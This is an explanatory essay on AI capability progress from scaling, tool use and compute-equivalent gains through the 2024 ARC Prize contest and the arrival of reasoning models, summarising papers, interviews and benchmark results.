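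Loss has nevertheless kept falling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's measurements of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, with the decline accelerating steeply in 2026. The test text is computer code, so these numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as proof of the title's claim, but he would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data and methods.

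### Whether lower loss brings broader ability

In 2020 the main support for this step was that GPT-3 could do many things GPT-2 could not. Chinchilla provided a cleaner comparison, because it used about the same training compute as Gopher but reached a lower loss. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result, to be 63.4 percent.

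Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of tests, the few tasks where it did worse included mathematical induction and logical arguments. These subjects call for exact reasoning, where Chollet would expect a network to struggle. But some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

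nost thought that people were reading too much into GPT-3's results. On most tasks it did about as well with examples in its input as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after extra training on the task. Either the prompts were hiding much of what GPT-3 could do, or the additional size had added surprisingly little. A larger model may also score higher because it is better at guessing what the prompt is asking for, even if it is no better at the task itself.

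Later data suggest that lower pretraining loss explains only part of the improvement in language models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the ability of reasoning models with public parameters, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Lower loss does seem to bring broader ability, but developers have found other ways to broaden it, above all reinforcement learning.

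### Whether broader ability adds up to AGI

The argument for this step is that predicting text perfectly would require the knowledge and skills used to write it. A model has to know the mathematics to predict the next line of an advanced mathematics textbook, and it has to produce the arguments each economist would make to continue a debate between leading economists. Since people have written about almost everything they do, a good enough predictor would need almost every human skill that shows up in text.

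That might be enough for OpenAI's definition of AGI, but the ARC Prize definition also requires efficient learning. GPT-3's few-shot learning seemed to meet this requirement, because the model needed only a handful of examples of a task, but OpenAI's paper left open whether it was learning a new task or recognising one from its training. nost describes experiments by another blogger, janus, in which a clear enough instruction worked as well as a list of examples. This suggests recognition, because a model that was learning the task from the examples should have done worse without them.

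Chollet describes language models in much the same way. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he compares them to a store of millions of small programs. He says a model can fetch one and apply it in response to a prompt, but cannot combine several into a new program for a new task. His evidence is that GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Ord estimates that pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone. Both models scored well below what brute-force search had achieved in 2020.

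Believers in scale can reply that test scores may stay flat for years and then jump, even while the underlying ability improves smoothly. ARC's scoring makes this plausible, because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a solver fills in a grid of 100 cells and makes independent errors. If it gets each cell right 95 percent of the time, it solves fewer than 1 percent of grids. At 99 percent it solves 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it solves 90 percent.

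This reply fits any flat record, including that of a method that will never work, unless it comes with a prediction of when the score will rise. The score rose in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 percent. Chollet argued that this did not vindicate larger pretraining runs, because o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while it answered. He wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got the same result from GPT-4.

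## 2021 to mid-2024: giving language models tools, and pricing tools in compute

Giving a language model tools was another way to get more out of it, besides a larger training run. Models of the early 2020s often planned a calculation correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. From 2021, several research groups connected models to ordinary software that could calculate or look things up for them.

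### One tool call, step by step

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) asked ChatGPT to reason step by step about how many letters "intriguing" has. It split the word into syllables, spelled the third one "gue", and arrived at 11 instead of 10. Models are bad at this partly because they receive words as tokens, which are usually several letters long. When the researchers asked for a program instead, ChatGPT wrote a few lines of code that give the correct count.

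In that conversation a person had to run the code. A harness can do it automatically:

1. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example the Python expression len("intriguing"), followed by a marker that ends the request.
2. The harness detects the marker, pauses the model and passes the request to a Python interpreter.
3. The interpreter runs the code and returns 10.
4. The harness adds the 10 to the model's input, and the model continues writing from there.

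The model runs nothing itself, and the result is just more text for it to continue. The answer can therefore be only as good as the request. For example, if the model misspells the word in its code, the interpreter returns an exact count for the wrong word.

### How models learned to make the requests

A newly pretrained model doesn't know a tool's commands. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught them to GPT-3 by imitation. They built a text-only web browser in which the model could search, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and save quotations as references. They recorded about 6,000 cases of people answering questions with the same browser and trained GPT-3 on the recordings. At every step, the harness gave the model a new summary of the question, the current page and a few other details. This summary was the model's only memory of what it had done.

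Recordings of people are expensive. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, replaced them with a test based on loss, the same measure of prediction error that the scaling laws track. They took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, showed it a handful of examples for each tool, and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. Software ran all the calls. The team kept a call only if

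L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the next few tokens when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but not the result. The threshold τ sets how much a call must reduce the loss to be kept. Suppose a text reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 percent, passed a test. A calculator call for 400 / 1400 returns 0.29, which makes "29" much easier to predict, so the filter keeps the call. The filter makes mistakes, such as giving a fairly high score to a search for "fast train success" that returned an article about a 1971 pop single. The team then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in it. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

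The other approach needs no training, only worked examples in the prompt. In PAL, each example is a problem with a short Python program that solves it. The model writes a program for the new problem, and the interpreter runs it once. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used examples that alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, much the same loop that later agents use. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would write that it needed to find a certain person. It would then search Wikipedia for the name, receive the first five sentences of the article, and decide what to look up next.

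### Where the gains came from

PAL is the clearest test of what a tool adds, because Gao and colleagues also ran it without the interpreter. They used Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They also made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits.

| What Codex does | Solved, original numbers | Solved, large numbers |
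|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Reasons in words first | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Writes a program and works out the result itself | 23.2% | not reported |
| Writes a program that the interpreter runs | 72.0% | 61.2% |

How much the interpreter helps depends on the comparison. Removing it lowers PAL's score by 49 points, but the best method without a tool, reasoning in words, is only 6 points behind PAL on the original numbers. The tool matters more with large numbers. Reasoning in words, Codex could work out that a 5 percent discount on a $140 bag leaves $133. With a price of $3,921,772.07, it reasoned the same way but answered $3,730,654.07 instead of $3,725,683.47. The researchers compared 25 problems by hand, and in 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical with the original and large numbers. The result for large numbers may favor PAL slightly, because the researchers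 produced most of the answer key by running PAL's own programs. They checked 25 of these programs and found no errors.

Tools helped only models that were capable enough to use them. When text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, wrote programs instead of reasoning in words, its score on GSM8K fell from 26.5 to 8.6 percent. The same change raised its successor's score from 46.9 to 65.8 percent, and the next model's from 65.3 to 69.8. Schick and colleagues trained smaller models on tool calls and similarly found that most tools made no difference below about 775 million parameters. Tools therefore complemented scale, but on easy arithmetic they added less to a better model.

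PAL also shows that a language model can be a very strong guide in the search for programs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out that a blind search through Python would almost never find the program for an ARC puzzle. Codex wrote a suitable Python program for 72 percent of the word problems at the first attempt, with no search. But the model only had to translate each word problem into code, because the problem states the quantities and how they relate, whereas an ARC solver has to discover the rule from a few grids.

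Toolformer's performance depended heavily on the tool. On one set of arithmetic problems it scored 40.4 percent, against 14.8 for the same model with its tools switched off and 14.0 for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. On a test of factual statements it scored 53.5 percent, against 34.9 with tools off and 39.8 for GPT-3. Its tool for the factual test was another language model that specialised in answering questions, so that gain came partly from adding a second model. With only a simple Wikipedia search, Toolformer answered 48.8 percent of a set of trivia questions, while GPT-3 answered 65.9 percent without tools. The search often returned poor matches, and Toolformer could not rephrase a query or use one result in a second call.

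Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had shown it how to use the browser 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. But the system wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best. Judges preferred these picked answers to single answers from the same browsing model 68 percent of the time, so a good part of WebGPT's success came from making many attempts and choosing among them.

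ReAct had mixed results. PaLM did slightly worse with search on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, scoring 27.4 percent against 29.4 when it reasoned from memory. It did better with search at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9 percent against 56.3. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on the first task and found that invented facts caused 56 percent of those without search and none of those with it. But reasoning errors rose from 16 to 47 percent of failures with search, including cases where the model kept repeating the same step.

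ReAct did best in a text-based game of household tasks, where its best run of six succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the best run with actions but no written thoughts. Yao and colleagues attributed the difference to the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the result. Performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and small changes, such as using synonyms, could reduce it. This agrees with Chollet's view that language models of the time relied on familiarity, even when they could use a tool in a loop.

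### What an external memory adds in theory

Besides these practical gains, there is a theoretical argument that tools change what a language model can compute. For an input of a given length, a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, whether the token completes a common phrase or gives the answer to a long division. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to spread the steps over several tokens, which is why writing out the reasoning helps.

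*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the limit on how much text a model could take in, which at the time was often 4,096 tokens. A model with such a limit that always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can't do everything a computer can. For example, it can't check whether the opening and closing brackets match in a text of any length, because it would have to count without limit.

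Schuurmans removed the limit by giving Google's Flan-U-PaLM an external memory that it could read and write. In each cycle, the harness fetches a prompt from memory, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to, and passes it to the model. It then stores the values that the model's answer assigns, one of which determines the next prompt. The harness is limited to simple text matching so that it can't do the real computing itself. Schuurmans wrote a set of prompts that makes the system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program given enough memory and time. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, so the model receives at most 30 different prompts, and the imitation can be verified by checking its answer to each one.

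With unlimited memory and time, the combined system can therefore run any program that a computer can run. But this result is about running programs, and Schuurmans had to write the program by hand. At each step the model only applies one of 30 rules, which could equally well be looked up in a printed table. On Chollet's measure, Schuurmans gets the credit for the program because he built it in.

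*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that an unaided language model can also simulate a universal Turing machine if it may write without limit, using its own output in place of external memory. The practical advantage of a tool is reliability. A model that gets each written step right 99.9 percent of the time completes a thousand steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, while an interpreter runs millions of steps without one.

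These proofs rebut the claim that language models cannot carry out certain computations even in principle. They give little support to the view that scale plus tools is enough for AGI, because a system that can run any program still has to find the right one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If tools and larger training runs both raise scores, it is natural to ask how much of one is worth how much of the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps to calculate:

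1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the enhancement, such as a tool.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its compute gain on those tests is at least about 20. It showed no significant improvement on translation, so its gain there is 1.

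Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from scores in other papers, so many of their estimates are lower bounds:

| Enhancement | Kind | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Tool | 1 to over 20, depending on the task |
| WebGPT's browser | Tool | Over 13 on answering questions |
| Looking up similar passages while predicting text | Tool | Over 43 on one set of texts, almost none on two others |
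| A few solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one group of language tests, about 2 on two others |
| Reasoning step by step | Prompting | About 9 or more on several tests |
| LATS, an agent that explores and revises many solutions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on programming problems |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and any fine-tuning they needed usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise says that such additions can bring significant improvements at low cost. But step-by-step reasoning used up to ten times as much compute per answer, and LATS about 80 times as much. The estimate for WebGPT is also indirect, because it comes from training on more browsing demonstrations rather than from testing the model with and without the browser.

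A tool's compute equivalent is hard to interpret because it depends on how much extra compute helps with the task. Suppose a tool adds 4 points on each of two tests. If a hundredfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on the first test, the tool is equivalent to about 2.5 times the compute (100^(4/20)). If the same increase adds only 2 points on the second, the tool is equivalent to 10,000 times the compute (100^(4/2)), even though it added the same number of points. Minerva, a Google model that combined extra training on scientific papers with a vote among many answers, showed a similar disparity. By one method, its improvements were equivalent to 6 times the training compute on grade-school problems and 1,200,000 times on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The number is meaningless when a model cannot do the task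 at all without the tool, as with many jobs for agents.

The comparisons are also seldom well controlled. GPT-3 and Toolformer's base model belong to different families, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. By the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly half the compute, which would reduce Toolformer's lower bound from 20 to about 10. Researchers may also choose tests that favor their own method.

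Multiplying the gains also doesn't reliably give their combined effect. The bounds for Toolformer, solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and LATS multiply to 46,800, but nobody has shown that a model with all four performs like one trained with 46,800 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, because multiplying the gains would quickly give an extremely high total, but they had too little data to measure the effect. The PAL paper mentions a result consistent with that expectation. When other researchers gave a calculator to Codex, which was already reasoning in words, its GSM8K score rose by only 2.3 points.

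### "Unhobbling" and the forecast of AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, includes tools in a forecast that calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The chapter uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He compares the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the step from a preschooler to a bright high-school student, and asks whether the next four years will bring another increase of the same size.

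| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| More efficient algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw model to chatbot, no number | From chatbot to agent, no number |

The first two rows can be added together because an algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result has the same effect as ten times the compute. The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is somewhat generous. Aschenbrenner's trend rates are half an order of magnitude a year for each row, which gives a total of 4 over four years. With his central figure of 2 for algorithms, reaching 5 requires compute to grow by 3 orders of magnitude. He called that plausible, and growth of 2 very likely. By late 2026, the highest compute estimate for any training run, that of GPT-6 Astra,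 was about 45 times GPT-4's, an increase of just under 1.7 orders of magnitude.

"Unhobbling" is his word for removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include giving it tools, step-by-step reasoning, training on human preferences, scaffolding and longer inputs. His evidence includes tests on agent tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-4's raw model succeeded at 5 percent of the tasks, the version OpenAI released at 20 percent, and a later version with better training, tools and scaffolding at nearly 40 percent.

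His example for longer inputs was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, the model learned to translate into it about as well as a person with the same books. This bears on the ARC Prize definition of AGI because the model acquired a new skill from little material, though it needed the books in its input each time.

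Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as compute, and he leaves it out of the total. But he judges it roughly as large as the gain from more compute or the gain from better algorithms, and his conclusion depends on it. Those two gains might produce a cleverer chatbot, but to do a researcher's job a system also has to use a computer, remember its work and keep going for weeks.

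He cites a survey that puts the gain from such techniques on many tests at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times as much compute, which would add between 0.7 and 1.5 orders of magnitude to his total. The main objection is that this sum treats tools and compute as interchangeable, when the amount of compute a tool can replace depends on the task. If a task is to find a password in a computer's files, no amount of pretraining will help a model that cannot open a file, and one simple tool may be enough. A calculator does nothing for a model's translations, whereas more pretraining usually improves many abilities together.

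A defender of the forecast could drop the common scale and ask only whether a system with enough training and the right tools can do one particular job. That is a reasonable question, but answering it requires testing systems on that job rather than adding up orders of magnitude.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) did make this conversion. It estimates that effective training compute grows more than 10-fold a year from larger runs and better algorithms, and more than 30-fold a year when enhancements after training are included, citing Davidson and colleagues. Over four years, 10-fold annual growth compounds to 10,000-fold, and 30-fold to 810,000-fold. The larger figure holds only if each year's new enhancements triple effective compute on top of all earlier gains, and Davidson and colleagues had no data showing that gains accumulate this way.

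## June to November 2024: the first direct tests on ARC-AGI-1

On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest on ARC-AGI-1 with over a million dollars in prizes. Half a million dollars would go to the first team to solve 85 percent of the 100 private puzzles. Entries had to run offline on an older graphics chip within about 12 hours, about seven minutes per puzzle, and winners had to publish their code. These rules excluded the large commercial models, which could enter a separate public track without prizes. The best system at the time solved about a third of the private puzzles.

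Chollet and Knoop announced the contest on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, 2024). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, spent most of the interview arguing for the scaling view with Chollet.

### The argument about templates

Chollet told Patel that language models store small programs, which he called templates. Patel offered a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark on which the best models by then scored about 95 percent. In a class of 30 students, a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? On Chollet's account, a model has a template for subtracting several fractions from a total, and only has to put in the numbers to get the answer, 11. He did not mind people calling this reasoning, as long as they did not confuse it with the much harder task of building a new program when no template fits.

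Patel objected that people learn much the same way. Children drill algebra for years, he said, and nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely memorised algebra. Chollet agreed that school is mostly memorisation, but said people can also handle situations they have never met. Patel brought up Gemini 1.5's success with the Kalamang language, and Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template in its training data. He may be right, but he had no evidence for this, and one could explain almost any success that way afterwards. He relied on ARC as the test because its puzzles are simple and new, and language models did badly on them.

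Chollet conceded more when Patel raised grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, switches to a general rule. Chollet agreed that this produces real generalisation and attributed it to compression, since a network has limited room and a general rule takes up less of it than a list of answers. Patel asked why larger models would not keep learning increasingly general rules until they had learned how to learn. Chollet answered that a neural network is a curve fitted to data, which can only generalise to cases close to that data. He accepted that ability lies on a spectrum and that language models cover the earliest part of it, but he and Patel disagreed about whether more training could take a model through the rest.

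Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent on ARC within a year. He said that if one did, AGI would "quite possibly" be on track, provided that nobody had trained the model on puzzles designed to anticipate the test. He did not object to giving a model a code interpreter.

Late in the interview Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", because it had led the large laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because the excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other ideas. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) put the remark in a headline that October, but it dates from June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The figure was a guess. When Chollet's own organisation, ARC Prize (2024), announced the winners at the end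 of 2024, it wrote that progress towards AGI was no longer stalled and gave OpenAI's o1 as one of the reasons.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

During the interview Patel mentioned two friends who had just started trying language models on ARC. One of them was Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Later that month Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), described a system that he had built in about six days around OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle it works as follows:

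1. The harness shows GPT-4o the grids as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that change between input and output.
2. GPT-4o reads a few worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand. It then reasons about the rule and writes a Python program for it. It does this about 5,000 times.
3. The harness runs every program on the puzzle's example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
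4. If few programs pass, the harness picks the 12 that came closest and shows GPT-4o what each one got wrong. GPT-4o writes about 3,000 revised programs.
5. The programs that get every example right vote on the answer to the test input, and the harness submits the three most popular grids.

The score depended on which puzzles he used:

| Puzzles | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training puzzles, kept aside during development | About 8,000 | 72% |
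| 100 public evaluation puzzles | About 8,000 | 50% |
| Semi-private puzzles, in a smaller run for ARC Prize | 2,048 | 43% |

Greenblatt first presented the 50 percent as a record because the best earlier system had scored 34 percent. But that score was on the private puzzles, and the same system had scored about 52 percent on the public ones. Greenblatt said he would not have claimed a record if he had known this. His score on the semi-private test then put him at the top of the public track. The smaller run scored almost the same on that test as its 42 percent on the public set, which was evidence against the suspicion that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training.

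Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. With the best prompt and no revision, 1,024 programs per puzzle solved 30 percent of the puzzles. If each doubling kept adding 3 points, solving 50 percent would take about 100,000 programs per puzzle, and reaching the contest's target of 85 percent would take more than 300 million. Knoop and Chollet similarly estimated over 100 million, and argued that a system that needed so many attempts would not be AGI even if someone built the data centre for it. People solve the puzzles by thinking of a couple of possible rules and checking them.

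Having GPT-4o write 3,000 revisions of its earlier programs raised the score from 37 to 50 percent, whereas 3,000 new programs written from scratch would have added about 2 points. GPT-4o did much better when it could see how a program had failed. The prompts mattered too. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50 percent with his first prompt and no revision would have taken 1.5 million programs.

ARC Prize later compared Greenblatt's results with those of o1, whose accuracy also rose by a roughly constant amount each time its computation was multiplied by the same factor. ARC Prize expected this pattern wherever a search has an external check that can recognise the right answer. The examples in an ARC puzzle provide an imperfect check, because a program that fails them must be wrong but one that passes may still be wrong. Many real problems lack a check that is this clear and easy to run.

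Greenblatt concluded that language models do some learning while they answer. In his view, anyone who accepts his result has to give up one of these claims:

- Solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one.
- Picking the right program out of about 6,000 doesn't count as learning.
- Language models never learn anything while they answer.

He rejected the last of these. He argued that picking among 6,000 random Python programs would get nowhere, so GPT-4o must already have used the examples to come close to the right rule. He thought it learned weakly compared with a person, but he also blamed some of its failures on its inability to read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and on frequent off-by-one errors in its code. He expected ARC to become one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale", given suitable tools and prompts.

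Several readers replied that Greenblatt had done part of the thinking himself, by studying the benchmark and designing a method that would need redesigning for another kind of problem. Greenblatt answered that most of his work had been compensating for GPT-4o's poor vision and writing examples, and that nobody discounts an engineer's work because the engineer had schooling and design software. His answer is fair for the rule behind each puzzle, which GPT-4o had to find itself. But Greenblatt supplied the strategy of writing thousands of programs, testing them and repairing the best, and under the ARC Prize definition a general system would have to devise its own strategy for an unfamiliar kind of task.

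### Training on the puzzle itself

Teams in the main contest could not use GPT-4o. The leading teams instead changed a small model's weights for each puzzle, a method called test-time training. Jack Cole, whose team MindsAI led the field, was already doing this before the contest began. Chollet told Patel that Cole's system would score only 1 or 2 percent without it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) described the method in detail. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The system hides the output of each pair in turn and practises predicting it from the other two pairs. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids turns these exercises into as many as 250 practice puzzles that share the original rule. The system trains a small set of extra parameters on them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It then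 answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real test input and takes a vote. It trains a new set of extra parameters for each puzzle.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, test-time training and the voting together raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. A smaller model solved fewer than half as many puzzles without the flips and rotations, and 38 percent fewer when it was trained on single pairs rather than on whole puzzles with one output hidden. Larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored the same.

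The method also helped outside ARC, though less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of reasoning task, it raised the average score from 50.5 to 57.8 percent. Matching brackets was among the tasks that improved most, but the score for evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of exact calculation, fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent.

Chollet welcomed test-time training as a remedy for what he saw as the main fault of language models, which is that their weights are frozen while they answer. He called it a form of program synthesis because it combines pieces the model already has to fit the new puzzle. But it adjusts weights gradually, as all deep learning does. If a network can adapt to a new puzzle after training on three examples, the limit he described to Patel applies more to frozen networks than to neural networks in general.

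Cole's small model had also trained on millions of generated ARC-style puzzles, and Akyürek and colleagues first trained theirs on synthetic puzzles too. Chollet pointed out that a five-year-old does well without such practice. By his measure, much of these systems' skill therefore came from experience and from their developers.

### Writing a program or drawing the answer

A solver can find the rule and then apply it, which researchers call induction, or produce the answer directly, which they call transduction. Greenblatt's system used induction, and the models of Akyürek and colleagues used transduction. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training one network to write Python programs and another to write the output grid directly, with the same architecture and training puzzles.

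The program writer solved 38 percent of the public evaluation puzzles and the direct predictor 43 percent. Together they solved 56.75 percent, so each solved many puzzles that the other did not. Programs did better when a rule required exact calculation, such as counting, or combined several ideas. Direct prediction did better when the rule was more perceptual, such as how to continue a noisy pattern, which a person can see at once but would struggle to define in code. The two methods are easy to combine because the system can test programs on a puzzle's examples. It uses the answer from a program that passes, or the direct prediction if none does. A version cut down to fit the contest's computing limits did much worse.

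This division looks much like the two kinds of abstraction in Chollet's theory, one based on resemblance and one on exact structure, and it supports his proposal to combine them. But the division changed with training. Akyürek and colleagues report that Li's direct predictor originally solved only 42.2 percent of the puzzles that the program writer could solve, but 73.5 percent with their more elaborate test-time training. Some of this increase was expected because the predictor had improved overall, but its total score rose by only about a third, from 39.3 to 53.0 percent. Most of the extra progress was on puzzles that had seemed to need an explicit program.

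The two groups' combined system scored about 62 percent on the public puzzles, where people average 60.2 percent. It scored 47.5 percent on the semi-private set.

### The results of the contest

When the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had entered, and the best private score had risen from 33 to 55.5 percent. MindsAI achieved that score but would not publish its code, so the top prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later account of the benchmark series, describes this as the first ARC contest in which deep learning did well and calls test-time training the breakthrough. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the next year's winner built on the ARChitects' system.

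Entries on the public track could use large commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing, but they scored no higher:

| System | Track | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Main | Test-time training | 55.5% |
| ARChitects | Main | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | Public | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with repeated search | 53.6% |
| Li's and Akyürek's groups | Public | Programs and test-time training | 47.5% |
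| Greenblatt | Public | GPT-4o writes and revises programs | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Public | One direct answer | 14% |
| GPT-4o alone | Public | One direct answer | 5% |

Greenblatt's post had inspired the best public entry, which Jeremy Berman described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024). Berman wondered whether the leading models were already intelligent enough to solve ARC and only needed enough prompting. His system scored almost four times as high as the same model alone, and Greenblatt's more than eight times. A little of the difference is because the models alone had only one guess, but most of it is due to the harness and the extra computation.

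Model size may still matter despite the near tie between the tracks. The small models had trained for this kind of puzzle and adapted to each one, whereas the large ones were general products whose weights the entrants left unchanged. The two tracks also used different puzzles, and ARC Prize warned that the sets might not be equally hard. Still, special training evidently made up for a great deal of computing. At Greenblatt's rate of 3 points per doubling, 1,000 times as many programs would add about 30 points.

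The scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. ARC Prize's 100 private puzzles had not changed since 2019, and after some 10,000 scored attempts, entrants may have fitted their systems to them. The brute-force programs entered in 2020 had also solved about half of the puzzles between them.

### Scaling, program synthesis or both

Greenblatt's system combined program synthesis with one kind of scaling. It searched for programs that fit the examples, and it did better when it used more computation to answer. In a reply that readers quoted under Greenblatt's post, Chollet said that generating many programs, running them and keeping those that work is program synthesis guided by a language model. This was consistent with what he had already told Patel, which was that a code interpreter was legitimate and that the winners would combine deep learning with program search.

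Greenblatt thought this made Chollet's claim less interesting, because saying that program synthesis is necessary means little if every model with a Python interpreter counts as program synthesis. One reader replied that the claim could still be wrong, because a language model might score highly by writing out the grids directly.

Chollet could fairly say that pretraining had not been enough. GPT-4o alone solved very few of the puzzles, and to do much better it needed a search and an exact check, which he had said were missing. He had less reason to say that language models only retrieve stored programs, because GPT-4o, unlike a blind search, often found the right Python program within a few thousand attempts on puzzles he had designed to be new.

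Believers in scale could fairly say that ordinary pretraining had produced the model that guided the search, since GPT-4o was a general product that nobody had built to search for ARC programs. But scale had not solved the benchmark. The score was far below the target, and every few additional points doubled the cost. Greenblatt also did not try a weaker or stronger model in the same harness, so his experiment does not show how much of the result came from GPT-4o's size.

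Chollet argued, in the more careful version of his view, that language models recombine what they have stored only shallowly, while a general system must search deeply. ARC-AGI-1 was a poor test of this claim because, as he told Patel, the program that solves an ARC puzzle is extremely simple, so even a shallow search can succeed if the pieces it combines are good enough.

Test-time training came closest to the case the reader had described. The model writes grids directly and runs no programs, but the method changes the model's weights for every puzzle. Nobody had yet got a high score from a language model with fixed weights and no interpreter. OpenAI's o3, in December, was the first serious candidate to do so.

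## December 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and refinement loops

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5 percent with much more computation. As far as outsiders could tell, o3 had no code interpreter and its weights did not change between puzzles. It wrote out a long chain of reasoning and then the output grid.

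### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model. Its developer then trains it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The computer needs to check only the answer, but training makes all the text of a successful attempt, including the reasoning, more likely and all the text of a failed attempt less likely.

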